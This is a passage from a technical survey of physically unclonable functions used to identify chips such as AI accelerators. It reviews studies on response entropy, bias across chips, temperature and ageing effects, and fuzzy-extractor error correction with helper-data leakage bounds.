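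Wang, Selimis and colleagues measured a memory with a stronger bias in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (2020). They switched 16 Arduino boards on and off for two years and collected about 175 million readings. On average, 62.7% of the cells started at 1. For that bias, the formula above predicts an inter-chip distance of 46.8%, which is what they measured both at the start and after two years. With 256 bits, that much bias would produce seven or eight false matches in the imaginary fleet.

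The average min-entropy of these memories was 0.65 bits per cell. A probability of 0.627 would give 0.67, and the small sample can explain the difference. Wang and colleagues estimated *p*ₘₐₓ separately for each cell from only 16 boards. Even a fair cell produces eight 0s and eight 1s across 16 boards just a fifth of the time or so, and this method counts any chance imbalance as bias. It would therefore give a fair memory only about 0.75 bits per cell.

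Not every memory has such a bias. In the memory that Torrens and colleagues tested, 49.6% of the cells started at 1 and the inter-chip distance was 49.8%.

### Why a 50% average does not prove high entropy

The average inter-chip distance depends only on how often each position is 1 across the chips, so it does not measure whether one position helps predict another. Suppose every second cell in a 256-bit response copies the cell before it. The average distance is still 50%, but the response has only 128 independent bits, and the expected number of false matches in the fleet rises from 0.003 to 80,000.

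In that case the distances would vary more widely around the average than they should, so a careful tester could notice the problem. Other faults are harder to detect. If a circuit used a public algorithm to expand a 16-bit secret into 256 bits, a batch of 100 chips would usually look perfect. But only 65,536 responses would be possible, so in a fleet of five million, about 76 chips would share each one.

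Researchers therefore estimate how well an attacker could predict a bit from related ones. Katzenbeisser, Kocabaş and colleagues, in *PUFs* (2012), compared five PUF types on 96 test chips made in a 65-nanometre process. Each chip had 256 arbiter PUFs, 16 ring-oscillator PUFs and 4 SRAM PUFs, plus PUFs made from latches and flip-flops, two other kinds of one-bit store. They varied the supply voltage by 10% either way and tested most of the circuits between −40 and +85 °C. For each SRAM cell, they calculated the entropy left if an attacker knew the four adjacent cells. For ring oscillators, they assumed the attacker knew the results for neighbouring loops, and for arbiters, the responses to challenges that differed in one bit. They also ran a compression program on the responses, since a string that shrinks must contain a pattern. The slides from the group's conference talk, *PUFs* (2012),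 summarize the entropy estimates.

| PUF type | Inter-chip distance | Size after compression | Entropy per bit, given related bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 50% | 100% | entropy and min-entropy both above 80% |
| Ring oscillator | 50% | 77% | entropy about 75%, min-entropy below 2% |
| Arbiter | not ideal | about 50% | both below 1% |
| Flip-flop | varies with temperature and voltage | 77% to 98% | varies with temperature |
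| Latch | below 50% | 53% to 84% | varies with temperature |

SRAM and ring oscillators both had the ideal distance, yet the min-entropy of the ring oscillators was almost zero. Min-entropy reflects the most predictable case, and some comparisons between loops were nearly certain once the attacker knew related ones. Even the 75% figure is too high, because it assumes the attacker knows only a few neighbouring results. With 256 loops, the number of possible rankings limits the entropy to about 1,684 bits, or 5% of the 32,640 comparisons.

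Temperature is a separate concern for the latch and flip-flop types, because a chip's owner can control it. Flip-flop responses compressed to 77% of their size at −40 °C but only to 98% at +85 °C, so cooling the chip made them more predictable. Katzenbeisser and colleagues advise against both types where an adversary can lower the temperature. All 96 chips came from one production run, so the experiment could not reveal differences between batches.

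### Patterns that recur on every chip

A manufacturing process can also favour the same bit value at the same position on many chips, which researchers call bit-aliasing. It may be invisible on a single chip, because that chip's response can still contain equal numbers of zeros and ones, so finding it requires comparing a large number of chips.

In *A Large Scale Characterization of RO-PUF* (2010), Maiti, Casarona and colleagues tested 125 FPGA chips on boards borrowed from Virginia Tech students, who had bought them for their courses. They placed 512 ring oscillators on each chip, measured each oscillator 100 times and compared neighbouring oscillators to produce 511 bits per chip. The inter-chip distance averaged 47.3% and ranged from 39.0% to 56.4% over the 7,750 pairs. The intra-chip distance averaged 0.86% at normal temperature and voltage, and no chip averaged more than 1.4%. A threshold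 of 20% for telling chips apart, for example, would have left a wide margin on both sides.

Even so, some positions carried almost no information. At the worst position, 96.8% of the chips gave a 1, which leaves a min-entropy of less than 0.05 bits. These positions occurred at regular intervals and belonged to loops along two edges of the array, near blocks of memory. Maiti and colleagues suspected that the power supply there was uneven but did not establish the cause.

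Hesselbarth, Wilde and colleagues, in *Large Scale RO PUF Analysis over Slice Type, Evaluation Time and Temperature*, built a larger data set with 6,592 loops on each of 217 newer FPGAs. Loops beside the wiring that distributes the clock signal ran about 20 megahertz slower than the rest, which averaged roughly 455 megahertz. Random variation between loops on one chip was only about 1%, or 4.6 megahertz. Comparing a loop beside the clock wiring with one elsewhere would therefore give the same result on almost every chip. Loops in one of the FPGA's two kinds of logic block were about 5 megahertz slower than loops in the other, enough to give the same result on roughly three-quarters of chips. Hesselbarth and colleagues recommend comparing only loops with identical wiring.

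Comparing neighbouring loops removes much, but not all, of the pattern. *Statistic-Based Security Analysis of Ring Oscillator PUFs* (2019) reports that loop frequencies were correlated across the chip, while the bits from pairwise comparisons showed very little correlation. The remaining bias at individual bit positions limited a 256-bit response to about 241 bits of Shannon entropy.

SRAM also has layout patterns. *Impact of Orientation on the Bias of SRAM-Based PUFs* (2023) examined 50 chips and found that identical memory blocks shared a pattern of bias, whose direction depended on the block's orientation. In *PUF for the Commons* (2023), Kietzmann, Schmidt and Wählisch read the memory of 708 small networked devices in a public testbed. Certain positions favoured one value across the population, so an attacker who measured many similar devices could guess those bits correctly more than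 half the time. Kietzmann and colleagues still derived keys with more than 128 bits of security by using enough memory to compensate for the bias.

The 708-chip study also shows why small studies give unreliable estimates of min-entropy across chips: the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of chips. It is about 10% with 100 chips and just under 4% with 708. Most published PUF designs have been tested on far fewer chips than that.

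A designer can also adjust the amount of memory to its measured quality. *DUFT* (Imam, Zafar and Munir, 2026) describes a method that uses estimates of the SRAM's min-entropy and error rate to calculate how many rounds of reading a response needs to reach a target such as 128 bits. Memory with less entropy needs more rounds, which takes more time but no extra hardware. The paper's own hardware reached 128 bits under stated assumptions. If a small sample led the designer to overestimate the entropy, the response would be weaker than intended.

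These studies used FPGAs, microcontrollers and small test chips. Their percentages may not hold for an AI accelerator, which has a different layout and is made with a different process. But the accelerator's manufacturer could collect better data than any of these studies did, because enrolment already requires a reading from every chip. With five million enrolled responses, it could measure the bias at each position in the response precisely and search for near matches directly.

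### What ISO/IEC 20897 requires

Part 1 of ISO/IEC 20897, a two-part international standard for PUFs, defines six security requirements (ISO/IEC, 2020): steadiness (reproducibility), randomness, uniqueness, tamper-resistance, mathematical unclonability and physical unclonability. Which requirements apply depends on the use. Uniqueness is compulsory for key generation, identification and authentication. Randomness, meaning the entropy of the responses from a single chip, is compulsory for key generation and authentication but not for identification.

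Part 2, from ISO/IEC (2022), covers the tests. A tester can assess uniqueness from inter-chip Hamming distances or from statistical tests on responses from many chips. Measurements must cover a range of temperatures, voltages and humidities, including the extremes at which the device should work. If too few chips are available, the vendor may use a mathematical model of the circuit's random variation but must document why the model is valid.

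The choice between these methods matters because a distance test alone would pass the circuit in which every second cell copies its neighbour. The randomness test could catch that fault, but it is applied to one chip at a time and could miss a position that is 1 on nearly every chip. The vendor also chooses the threshold for uniqueness, based on how and where customers will use the PUF. A claim that a PUF meets the standard is therefore hard to interpret without the number of chips, the test method and the threshold. ISO/IEC have begun work on a second edition of Part 2 to replace the 2022 text.

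## Reproducibility: noise, temperature and ageing

A chip identity has to last as long as the chip, so a PUF's response must stay close to the enrolled response for years. The usual measure of this is the bit error rate, the share of response bits that differ from the enrolled response on a later reading. For a single cell, it is the share of readings that give the wrong value. A cell that should start at 1 and does so in 99% of power-ups has a bit error rate of 1%.

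Published error rates are hard to compare because researchers define the correct value differently. In *Reliability improvement of SRAM PUFs based on a detailed experimental study* (2024), Santana-Andreo, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues used each cell's most common value over many power-ups, while Wang and colleagues used the first reading of each board. If a cell gives its less common value with probability *e*, its error rate is *e* when compared with its most common value, but 2*e*(1 − *e*) when compared with a single earlier reading, because either reading may be the unusual one. For *e* = 1%, these rates are 1% and 1.98%. A manufacturer can therefore nearly halve the apparent noise of its steadier cells by enrolling each chip with the most common values from several readings.

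### Three causes of error

Electrical noise varies from one reading to the next. Temperature and supply voltage shift a response while the unusual conditions last. Ageing changes the transistors themselves, and much of that change is permanent. Taking the majority of repeated readings helps against noise, but a hot or old chip may give the same wrong bit every time.

Noise mostly affects the nearly balanced cells. In the memory that Torrens and colleagues tested, the average bit error rate was 4.5%. The 8% of cells without a strong tendency toward 0 or 1 had an error rate of about 30% and accounted for roughly half of all errors.

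### Temperature and supply voltage

Heat changes both the threshold voltage of a transistor and the speed at which charge moves through it. Comparing two parts cancels most of this change, but not all transistors change equally, and the difference can reverse the result when the two parts are nearly equal. For example, suppose two ring oscillators run at 2,500 MHz and 2,499 MHz at 25 °C. If the first slows by 1.25 MHz per degree and the second by 1.22, their frequencies become equal at about 58 °C, and above that the bit flips. With the same rates of slowing, a pair 20 MHz apart would keep its order at any temperature the chip could survive.

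Zeinzinger and colleagues measured the effect of temperature on 14 boards of each of their two STM32 models. They enrolled every board from 50 readings at 25 °C and then took 50 more at each of three temperatures.

| Model | Errors at 10 °C | Errors at 25 °C | Errors at 50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F401RE | 5.29% | 3.87% | 5.35% |
| F446RE | 6.79% | 4.24% | 7.72% |

The worst reading from an F446RE at 50 °C had 11.4% errors, while the F401RE rarely exceeded 6.5%. Both models come from the same family and the same 90-nanometre process, so a designer can't assume that a good result for one chip applies to a similar one. Both heating and cooling the boards raised the error rate. Zeinzinger and colleagues conclude that the error rate depends on the difference from the enrolment temperature rather than on the absolute temperature, at least within this narrow range.

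In *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2019) read 16,384 cells on each of 23 microcontrollers, 100 times at each of five temperatures from −15 to 80 °C. Errors increased with the distance from the enrolment temperature, whichever temperature they chose for enrolment. They therefore propose enrolling each chip at several temperatures and letting the verifier try each stored response in turn. In their illustration, a chip read at −25 °C has 10% errors against a response enrolled at 25 °C, but only 5% against one enrolled at 0 °C. The chip does no extra work, but the manufacturer has to heat and cool every chip before sale, and the verifier has to store the responses. The method therefore can't be used in schemes where the response never leaves the chip.

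Supply voltage has less influence, because both halves of a symmetrical circuit receive the same voltage. Katzenbeisser and colleagues found that a ±10% change raised the error rate only slightly in all five types of PUF on their 96 chips. The arbiter, ring-oscillator and SRAM PUFs stayed below 10% errors in every test, including those at −40 and +85 °C. The latch and flip-flop types had much higher error rates in the cold, possibly because their circuits lack the same symmetry. How fast the supply voltage rises also has a small effect on SRAM PUFs. *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs for Advanced FinFET* (Masoumian, Maes and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of ramps between 1 and 50 microseconds, in which slower ramps generally gave slightly fewer errors.

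Activity elsewhere on the chip was a greater problem for arbiter PUFs. Each of the 96 chips contained a core that could run encryption continuously to imitate a busy processor. Switching it on significantly raised the error rate of arbiter PUFs close to the core, but those farther away showed no direct effect. It hardly affected the other PUF types. Katzenbeisser and colleagues ran this test only at room temperature and normal voltage, so it does not show what happens when a hot chip is also busy.

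Few of these silicon tests went above 85 °C. gHale (2026), in *Securing Chips From Extreme Heat to Cold*, reports on a PUF made from metal oxides that worked from −50 to 150 °C. Yishu Zhang's group at Zhejiang University described it in the *International Journal of Extreme Manufacturing*. Each element consists of a 10-nanometre film of hafnium oxide on a 40-nanometre film of tungsten oxide, between two metal contacts. A voltage pulse lines up the gaps left by missing oxygen atoms into a conducting path, which dissolves when the voltage stops. The time this takes varies between elements, and this variation provides the fingerprint.

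The prototype, a grid of 32 by 32 elements, made no errors in 100,000 cycles at room temperature and had an error rate of 0.01859% at 150 °C. At that rate, about one 256-bit reading in 21 would contain a wrong bit, so a key read at that temperature would need error correction or a repeated reading. The 100,000 cycles tested repeated use, not years at high temperature. The group has yet to build larger arrays and put the amplifying circuits on a complete, packaged chip.

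### How a transistor ages

The dopant atoms that give a transistor its threshold stay in place, but charge slowly builds up in the very thin insulating layer between the gate and the channel. While the transistor is on, the gate voltage creates a strong field across this layer, and some charge becomes trapped in defects in the layer or at its edge. The trapped charge counteracts the gate voltage, so the transistor needs a higher voltage to turn on. This effect, called bias temperature instability (BTI), speeds up with higher voltage and higher temperature.

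In an SRAM cell, the stored value determines which transistors are on and therefore which ones age. Consider a cell that starts at 1 because the upper transistor feeding Q has the lower threshold:

1. For as long as the cell holds its 1, the low voltage at QB keeps the upper transistor feeding Q switched on.
2. BTI gradually raises the threshold of that transistor. Its twin is off and hardly changes in this way.
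3. The difference between the two thresholds shrinks, so noise can more easily tip the next power-up towards 0.
4. If the threshold rises far enough, the twin has the advantage and the cell usually starts at 0.

The same happens, with the values swapped, to a cell that starts at 0, so any cell that keeps storing its start-up value drifts towards the opposite one. In the simple noise model introduced earlier, a cell whose imbalance is three times the noise gives its usual value 99.9% of the time. If ageing removes two-thirds of the imbalance, this falls to 84%. If ageing goes twice as far, the imbalance reverses and the cell gives the wrong value 84% of the time.

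BTI also affects the lower transistors, particularly in processes with newer insulating materials, though Santana-Andreo and colleagues found no significant change in the lower transistors they tested in a 65-nanometre process. Some of the trapped charge escapes when the voltage is removed. In the upper transistors, most of the recovery took place within 100 seconds, but a few still showed damage after two weeks without power.

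A second mechanism, hot-carrier injection, occurs when a high voltage along the channel accelerates charge until some of it enters the insulating layer. The resulting damage is mostly permanent. Hot-carrier injection usually happens during switching, but a related form can affect a transistor that is off with a high voltage across it. An SRAM cell at rest always contains two such transistors. Santana-Andreo and colleagues argue that models with BTI alone cannot explain why some of the cells they observed became more stable with age, while others recovered and then became unstable again.

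### Storing the inverse value

The stored value decides which side of the cell ages, so a designer can choose it to make ageing reinforce the cell's start-up value. If a cell starts at 1, the device writes a 0 to it and leaves it there. The transistor that lost the start-up race then stays on, so its threshold rises and it loses by a wider margin next time. *Method Of Reducing The Occurrence Of Burn-in Due To Negative Bias Temperature* (Schrijen and Tuyls, 2011), a patent application, describes writing the inverse of an earlier start-up pattern.

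Maes and van der Leest (2014), in *Countering the effects of silicon aging on SRAM PUFs*, tested various stored patterns in an accelerated ageing experiment on 65-nanometre memory. Many patterns did less damage than leaving the start-up values in memory, and some made the PUF more reliable than when it was new. Storing such a pattern requires no change to the circuit and no work before the chip is sold.

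Storing the inverse of the PUF response creates a security risk, because anyone who reads it can recover the response by flipping every bit. The device keeps this equivalent secret in memory the whole time, so the designer needs a separate block of memory that other programs cannot read. The device should also invert the enrolled values, recovered through error correction, instead of the latest raw reading. If a cell has just started at the wrong value, storing the inverse of that value would reinforce the error.

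Deliberate damage can have a similar effect. Bhargava and Mai used hot-carrier injection to strengthen the existing imbalance in PUF elements. In their tests, 1,600 elements treated this way produced no errors between −20 and 85 °C or with the supply voltage 20% above or below normal. The damage is lasting, so the device does not have to repeat it at every start-up, but the chip needs circuits that can apply the stress.

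### Choosing cells that will stay stable

Another approach is to leave unreliable cells out of the response. Gao and colleagues kept only cells that gave the same value in ten readings, which reduced errors more than taking a majority of nine readings. Ten readings are still a fairly weak filter, because a cell with a 5% error rate passes about 60% of the time.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor for Energy Harvesting*, used up to 300 power cycles to select 128 cells from each block of 1,216, aiming for no more than one error per response. They chose stable cells surrounded by other stable cells, on the theory that stable cells cluster, but their own counts don't support this. On average 901 cells in a block were stable. If these were scattered at random, about 149 would have three stable neighbours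 on each side, but Pham and colleagues found 127. Torrens and colleagues and Santana-Andreo and colleagues also saw no link between a cell's position and its stability. The method probably works mainly because of the repeated readings.

A memory cell that gives no errors when new may become unstable with age. Santana-Andreo and colleagues tested 832 cells, of which 788 gave no errors in 400 power-ups, but 91 of these became unstable after accelerated ageing. A better predictor was how strongly each cell resisted being flipped. To measure this, they stored a 1, lowered the supply voltage, restored it and checked whether the 1 had survived, repeating the test at lower and lower voltages, and then did the same with a 0. A large difference between the voltages at which the cell lost each value indicates a strong imbalance. The 223 cells with the largest differences made no errors at any stage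 of the experiment. Using only those cells would mean discarding almost three-quarters of the memory, and because the cut-off was derived from the same cells, another batch might need a stricter one.

### Why ring oscillators and arbiters age differently

An SRAM cell that holds one value keeps one side under constant stress but not the other. In a running ring oscillator, every transistor switches on and off continually, so BTI affects each of them about half the time. The switching also causes hot-carrier damage. Ganta and Nazhandali's *Study of IC Aging on Ring Oscillator Physical Unclonable Functions* attributes the ageing of these PUFs mainly to these two mechanisms.

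Two loops that run for equal periods slow down by similar amounts, so comparing them cancels most of the change. Individual transistors still age differently at random, which can change which loop is faster in pairs whose speeds were initially close. A loop that runs more often than its partner also consistently slows down more, so a designer should run paired loops for the same length of time and stop them between readings. Writing an inverse value does not help because a loop does not store a value.

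An arbiter PUF's two paths also age in parallel, but the latch at the end is a small memory cell with its own imbalance. *Aging of Delay PUFs* (2016) simulated 16,384 such latches separately from the switch chain, and more than 1% gave a different result after a year. In simulations of the loop PUF, a related design, the spread between circuits grew fastest in the first months.

### What the ageing tests measured

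Three experiments on SRAM show how much the conditions matter. Wang and colleagues ran their 16 Arduino boards at room temperature and normal voltage, powering them for 3.8 seconds and then cutting the power for 1.6 seconds. For 10,000 seconds, Santana-Andreo and colleagues applied 2.5 volts to cells designed for 1.2 volts, while each cell held its usual start-up value. Masoumian and colleagues used two commercial boards with 14-nanometre FinFET chips, in which each transistor's channel is a thin upright fin with the gate around it. They kept the memories at 75 °C for 18 weeks and took readings at 25 °C.

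| Test | Samples | Errors at the start | Errors after ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 boards | 2.49% | 2.97% after two years |
| Santana-Andreo and colleagues | 832 cells | 0.78% | 7.93% at once, 5.33% after 14 days without power |
| Masoumian and colleagues | 4 memories on 2 boards | 4% to 6% | below 13% after 18 weeks |

Errors reached only 3.25% in the worst of Wang's boards. The share of cells that never changed in 1,000 readings fell from 85.9% to 83.7%. Wang and colleagues, who worked for the PUF company Intrinsic ID, compared their result with an accelerated test in which errors rose from 5.3% to 7.2% over the equivalent of two years. They concluded that accelerated tests exaggerate ageing. But the accelerated test used a different chip, so some or all of the difference may be due to the chip's design.

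The frequent restarts, about 11 million per board, may also have protected the Arduino boards. Once a cell has drifted close to balance, it sometimes starts at the opposite value, and holding that value pushes it back. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why errors increased more slowly after the first year. A cell that holds one value for months has no such correction and can drift past balance. Several of the cells that Santana-Andreo and colleagues stressed went from always starting at one value to always starting at the other.

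Masoumian and colleagues report that errors increased by 1 to 1.2 percentage points a month after converting test time into normal time. They compare this with a figure of 0.74% from Wang and colleagues and conclude that older technologies age more slowly. However, Wang's figure is growth relative to the existing error rate, and the absolute increase was about 0.02 percentage points a month. The absolute rates therefore differ about fiftyfold, but this gap combines the effects of the manufacturing process, the restarts and any error in the time conversion. An earlier comparison that Masoumian and colleagues cite provides better evidence on the manufacturing process. It found that 16-nanometre FinFET memory aged more than 28-nanometre memory with flat transistors.

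Storing the inverse of the start-up values also worked in the newer process. Errors fell below their starting level, whereas they increased in all four memories when the memories kept their start-up values.

### Converting stress into years

An accelerated test applies extra heat or voltage and then multiplies the test time by an acceleration factor. Masoumian and colleagues use a model in which the threshold shift is proportional to

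*V*^α × exp(*E*/*kT*) × *t*^*n*

where *V* is the voltage, *T* the absolute temperature, *t* the time and *k* Boltzmann's constant. The other constants come from earlier measurements: α = 3.5, *n* = 0.25 and *E* = −0.02 electronvolts. Setting the shift under stress equal to the shift in normal use and solving for the ratio of the two times gives the acceleration factor:

AF = (*V*ₛ/*V*₀)^(α/*n*) × exp[(*E*/*kn*) × (1/*T*ₛ − 1/*T*₀)]

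The subscript *s* marks the stress conditions and 0 the normal ones. Heating the chips from 25 to 75 °C at the normal voltage makes them age 1.56 times as fast, so 18 weeks of stress are equivalent to 28 weeks under normal conditions, or a little over half a year. Voltage has a much stronger effect because α/*n* is 14. Raising the voltage by 10% makes the chips age 3.8 times as fast.

Large acceleration factors depend heavily on the formula's constants. Santana-Andreo and colleagues used a different model, but by this formula their 10,000 seconds at 2.5 volts would correspond to about nine years at 1.2 volts, or about two years if the exponent were 12 instead of 14. The conversion also assumes that stress speeds up normal damage without adding other kinds, and that the stored data and unpowered periods resemble those in real use.

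Predicting long-term errors from a short test requires a further assumption about how errors grow over time. Masoumian and colleagues extrapolate their monthly increase linearly to 36 percentage points or more over three years, which would make the PUF almost useless. Their own model implies a much smaller increase. With *n* = 0.25, the threshold shift doubles only when the elapsed time increases 16-fold. If errors grow in proportion to the shift, the drift would increase by a factor of about 1.6 over six times the test period, bringing total errors to between 13% and 17%. Similarly, in their simulation of up to about three years at 75 °C, 17.5% of cells need correction, or 4.5% with the inverse pattern.

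### Accelerators that run hot for years

A data-centre accelerator may spend most of its life at a temperature like that of the FinFET test. For such a chip, 18 weeks at 75 °C are 18 weeks of service, so the conversion to half a year doesn't apply. If its memory behaved like the 14-nanometre samples and kept its start-up values throughout, errors could approach 13% within the first five months. Extrapolating to five years with the same time exponent gives roughly 16% to 20%. Wang and colleagues put the limit of practical error correction at about 25%, so the key might still be recoverable, but with little margin for the added errors of a restart at an unusual temperature.

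A chip designer can avoid most of this drift by reserving a small SRAM block for the PUF. Once the chip has read the start-up pattern, it could store the inverse of that pattern in the block or cut the block's power, since the main ageing mechanisms need voltage. There would be less control on an existing accelerator whose firmware borrows ordinary memory. That memory would probably hold changing data, which is likely to do less harm than storing the start-up pattern but would not reliably strengthen the pattern.

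The dependence on enrolment temperature should carry over from microcontrollers, because it follows from the way the circuit compares transistors. It matters if the factory enrols a chip at 25 °C and the server later restarts while still hot. Enrolling the chip near the middle of its expected temperature range would reduce the largest difference between enrolment and operating temperature. The interference that Katzenbeisser and colleagues found with a small encryption core is also relevant, since an accelerator's computing cores draw far more power. An SRAM PUF responds before those cores start work, but an arbiter PUF that has to answer during a computation would need to sit well away from them or have its own clean power supply.

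The actual error rates do not carry over, because none of these ageing tests used an accelerator or a process finer than 14 nanometres, and the FinFET test covered only two boards. No test combined years of heat, a heavy computing load and long periods without a restart. A manufacturer could provide much of the missing data by reading the PUFs in its own servers at every restart and publishing the results.

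Rare failures would still matter in export control. If one chip in 10,000 lost its key, a fleet of five million would contain 500 genuine chips that could not be identified, and a verifier could not immediately distinguish them from missing chips. The owner also controls the cooling and may control the supply voltage, so some failures could be deliberate.

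## Error correction: from a noisy response to a fixed key

A verifier that compares responses directly can accept one with a few wrong bits, but a cipher needs the exact key, since data encrypted with one key is unreadable with another that differs in a single bit. Hashing the response first does not help because, as Pham and colleagues note, one flipped bit changes many bits of the hash. At a bit error rate of 5%, a 128-bit response comes back without errors only about once in 700 power-ups, and at 10%, about once in 720,000.

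The chip must therefore remove every error before it uses the response. It can't tell from a new reading alone which bits are wrong, so it needs extra information from enrolment, called helper data. Designers assume that an attacker can read this data. *Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation* (Delvaux, Gu and colleagues, 2015) points out that if the chip had secure permanent memory for it, there would be much less reason to use a PUF.

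### The code-offset construction

An error-correcting code is a set of permitted bit strings, or codewords, any two of which differ in several positions. If noise changes a few bits of a codeword, a decoder can recover the original by finding the nearest codeword. A PUF response is a random string and almost never a codeword, so the code-offset construction stores the difference between the response and a randomly chosen codeword. *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) traces the idea to a "fuzzy commitment" scheme that Juels and Wattenberg published in 1999.

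Enrolment has three steps:

1. Read the response *r*.
2. Pick a random codeword *c*.
3. Store *h* = *r* XOR *c* as helper data and discard *c*.

Whenever the chip needs the key, it does the following:

1. It reads a new response *r′*, which equals *r* XOR *e*, where *e* marks the errors.
2. It computes *r′* XOR *h*. The two copies of *r* cancel, which leaves *c* XOR *e*, the old codeword with the new errors.
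3. It decodes this to *c*.
4. It computes *c* XOR *h*, which is exactly *r*.
5. It hashes *r* to obtain the key.

The simplest code repeats every bit three times. Its only codewords are 000 and 111, and the decoder takes the majority. The table shows the whole procedure for six cells in two blocks of three.

| Step | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled response *r* | 101 | 110 |
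| Random codeword *c* | 111 | 000 |
| Helper data *h* | 010 | 110 |
| Later response *r′* | 111 | 110 |
| *r′* XOR *h* | 101 | 000 |
| After majority decoding | 111 | 000 |
| Recovered response | 101 | 110 |

The middle cell of the first block flipped, and the decoder corrected it. If the first two cells had flipped instead, the new reading of that block would be 011. XOR with the helper data gives 001, which decodes to 000, so the chip recovers 010, the enrolled block with every bit inverted. The chip would then derive the wrong key, and it could detect the error only if it had a hash of the correct key for comparison.

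An attacker who reads 010 in the helper data knows that the first block is either 010 or 101. If the cells are fair, both are equally likely, so the three cells yield one secret bit.

The helper data can be shortened from three bits to two: one for whether the second cell agrees with the first, and one for whether the third does. This method, called the syndrome construction, stores *n* − *k* bits instead of *n* for an *n*-bit response and a code with *k* free bits. Dodis and colleagues show that the two constructions are equivalent, so the longer helper data reveals no more about the response than the shorter.

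### What a fuzzy extractor guarantees

Dodis and colleagues also defined what such a procedure must achieve. A fuzzy extractor consists of two algorithms. Gen runs at enrolment and turns a response *r* into a key *K* and helper data *P*. Rep runs later and computes a key from a new response *r′* and *P*. The two algorithms must meet two conditions.

The first is correctness, which means that Rep returns exactly *K* if *r* and *r′* differ in at most *t* positions. The definition does not specify Rep's output if they differ in more.

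The second is security. For every distribution of responses with a min-entropy of at least *m*,

SD((*K*, *P*), (*U*, *P*)) ≤ ε

where *U* is a string of fair coin tosses as long as *K*. SD is the statistical distance, half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. In words, suppose an attacker has the helper data and receives either the real key or a random string. No amount of computing power lets the attacker distinguish the two cases with an advantage greater than ε. Dodis and colleagues suggest 2⁻⁸⁰ as small enough in practice.

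The security condition depends on *m*, which must be estimated from measurements on real chips. Small samples and hidden patterns make this difficult, as described earlier. If the estimate is too high, the proof remains valid but no longer applies to the chip.

The length of the key, in bits, is at most

ℓ = *m* − (*n* − *k*) − 2 log₂(1/ε) + 2

The term *n* − *k* is the number of bits lost to error correction. The terms with ε give the bits lost in turning an uneven response into a nearly uniform key, which come to 158 for ε = 2⁻⁸⁰. The formula assumes that Gen picks its hash function at random from a suitable family. Delvaux and colleagues list some designs that do this and many that use one fixed hash function, such as SHA-1 or the more compact SPONGENT. Designers who use a fixed function usually leave out the 158-bit loss, and the security of their designs then depends on an assumption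 about the hash instead of a proof.

### A design for a 10% error rate

Threefold repetition is too weak for a real key. At a 10% error rate, the majority vote is wrong in 2.8% of blocks, so a key made from 128 blocks would fail 97% of the time. More repetition helps but is an inefficient way to remove the last few errors. Designers therefore often combine a short repetition code, which removes most errors, with a more powerful code that corrects the rest.

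The powerful code is often a BCH code, named after its three inventors. BCH(255,131) has codewords of 255 bits, 131 of which can be chosen freely, and corrects any pattern of up to 18 errors. If each of the 255 bits uses seven cells, the design needs 1,785 cells.

A block of seven cells decodes wrongly if at least four are in error. At a 10% error rate, the probability is

Σ C(7, *j*) × 0.1^*j* × 0.9^(7−*j*) for *j* = 4 to 7, or about 0.27%

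The BCH decoder then receives 255 bits with an average of 0.7 errors. The probability of more than 18 is about 2 in 10²¹. The same calculation for noisier cells gives very different results:

| Errors in the cells | Errors after repetition | Chance that the key fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 2 in 10²¹ |
| 15% | 1.2% | 5 in 10¹⁰ |
| 20% | 3.3% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 25% | 7.1% | more than 4 in 10 |

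Delvaux and colleagues give one failure in a million as a common target. The design easily beats that target at a 15% error rate, but at 20% its failure rate is a thousand times too high. For the hot FinFET memory described earlier, the extrapolated error rate after five years was 16% to 20%. A chip that worked in the factory could therefore start failing to reproduce its key late in its service life, so a designer has to size the code for that age and the worst temperature.

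According to *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026), a review of hardware security, that margin brings more redundancy, larger decoding circuits, more helper data and longer delays. These overheads can grow quickly with a poorly suited method. Zeinzinger and colleagues tried a fuzzy extractor that uses no error-correcting code. It stores many locked copies of the key, each of which opens with a different subset of the response bits, so a later reading can recover the key if just one subset has no errors. The helper data grew from 30 KiB to tolerate four errors to 1,600 KiB for eight, about three times the permanent memory of their microcontrollers.

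The failure rates in the table are also based on the assumption that every cell has the same chance of error. Delvaux and colleagues call this model naive and warn that it hides differences between chips. An average failure rate of one in a million could mean that every chip fails once in a million restarts, which a retry would fix, or that one chip in a million almost never recovers its key.

### How much the helper data reveals

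The design starts with 1,785 bits and has 131 free bits, so its helper data can reveal up to 1,785 − 131 = 1,654 bits about the response. With perfectly fair cells, 131 bits remain, just enough for a 128-bit key. Any entropy the cells lack is subtracted from those 131 bits. To guarantee 128 bits, the response needs a min-entropy of 1,782 bits, or 0.998 bits per cell.

Hardly any memory is that good. If each cell starts at 1 with a probability of 51%, its min-entropy is 0.9714 bits, and the guarantee falls to 1,785 × 0.9714 − 1,654, or about 80 bits. In the memory Torrens and colleagues tested, 49.6% of the cells started at 1, and even that smaller bias would leave only about 110 bits.

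This worst-case bound assumes that every bit of helper data gives the attacker new information, but when cells are biased, the helper data is partly predictable and reveals less. Delvaux and colleagues derived the exact loss for repetition codes and found the general bound "overly pessimistic". For a block of seven cells that favour 1, the attacker's best guess is always the candidate with more 1s, so the remaining min-entropy is −log₂ of the probability that at least four of the seven cells are 1. At a bias of 51%, this is 0.938 bits per block, or 239 bits across the 255 blocks. The BCH code can reveal at most 124 of these bits, which leaves at least 115.

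| Share of cells starting at 1 | General bound | Bound with exact loss for repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 131 bits | 131 bits |
| 51% | 80 bits | 115 bits |
| 52% | 30 bits | 100 bits |
| 60% | nothing guaranteed | 2 bits |

The better bound guarantees some secrecy when a memory is slightly biased, but not when it is strongly biased. If 60% of the bits are ones, an attacker might learn from the helper data that a block is either 1111110 or 0000001. The first is 7.6 times as likely, so guessing it succeeds 88% of the time. At 62.7% ones, the average on Wang and colleagues' Arduino boards, even the better bound does not guarantee any secrecy.

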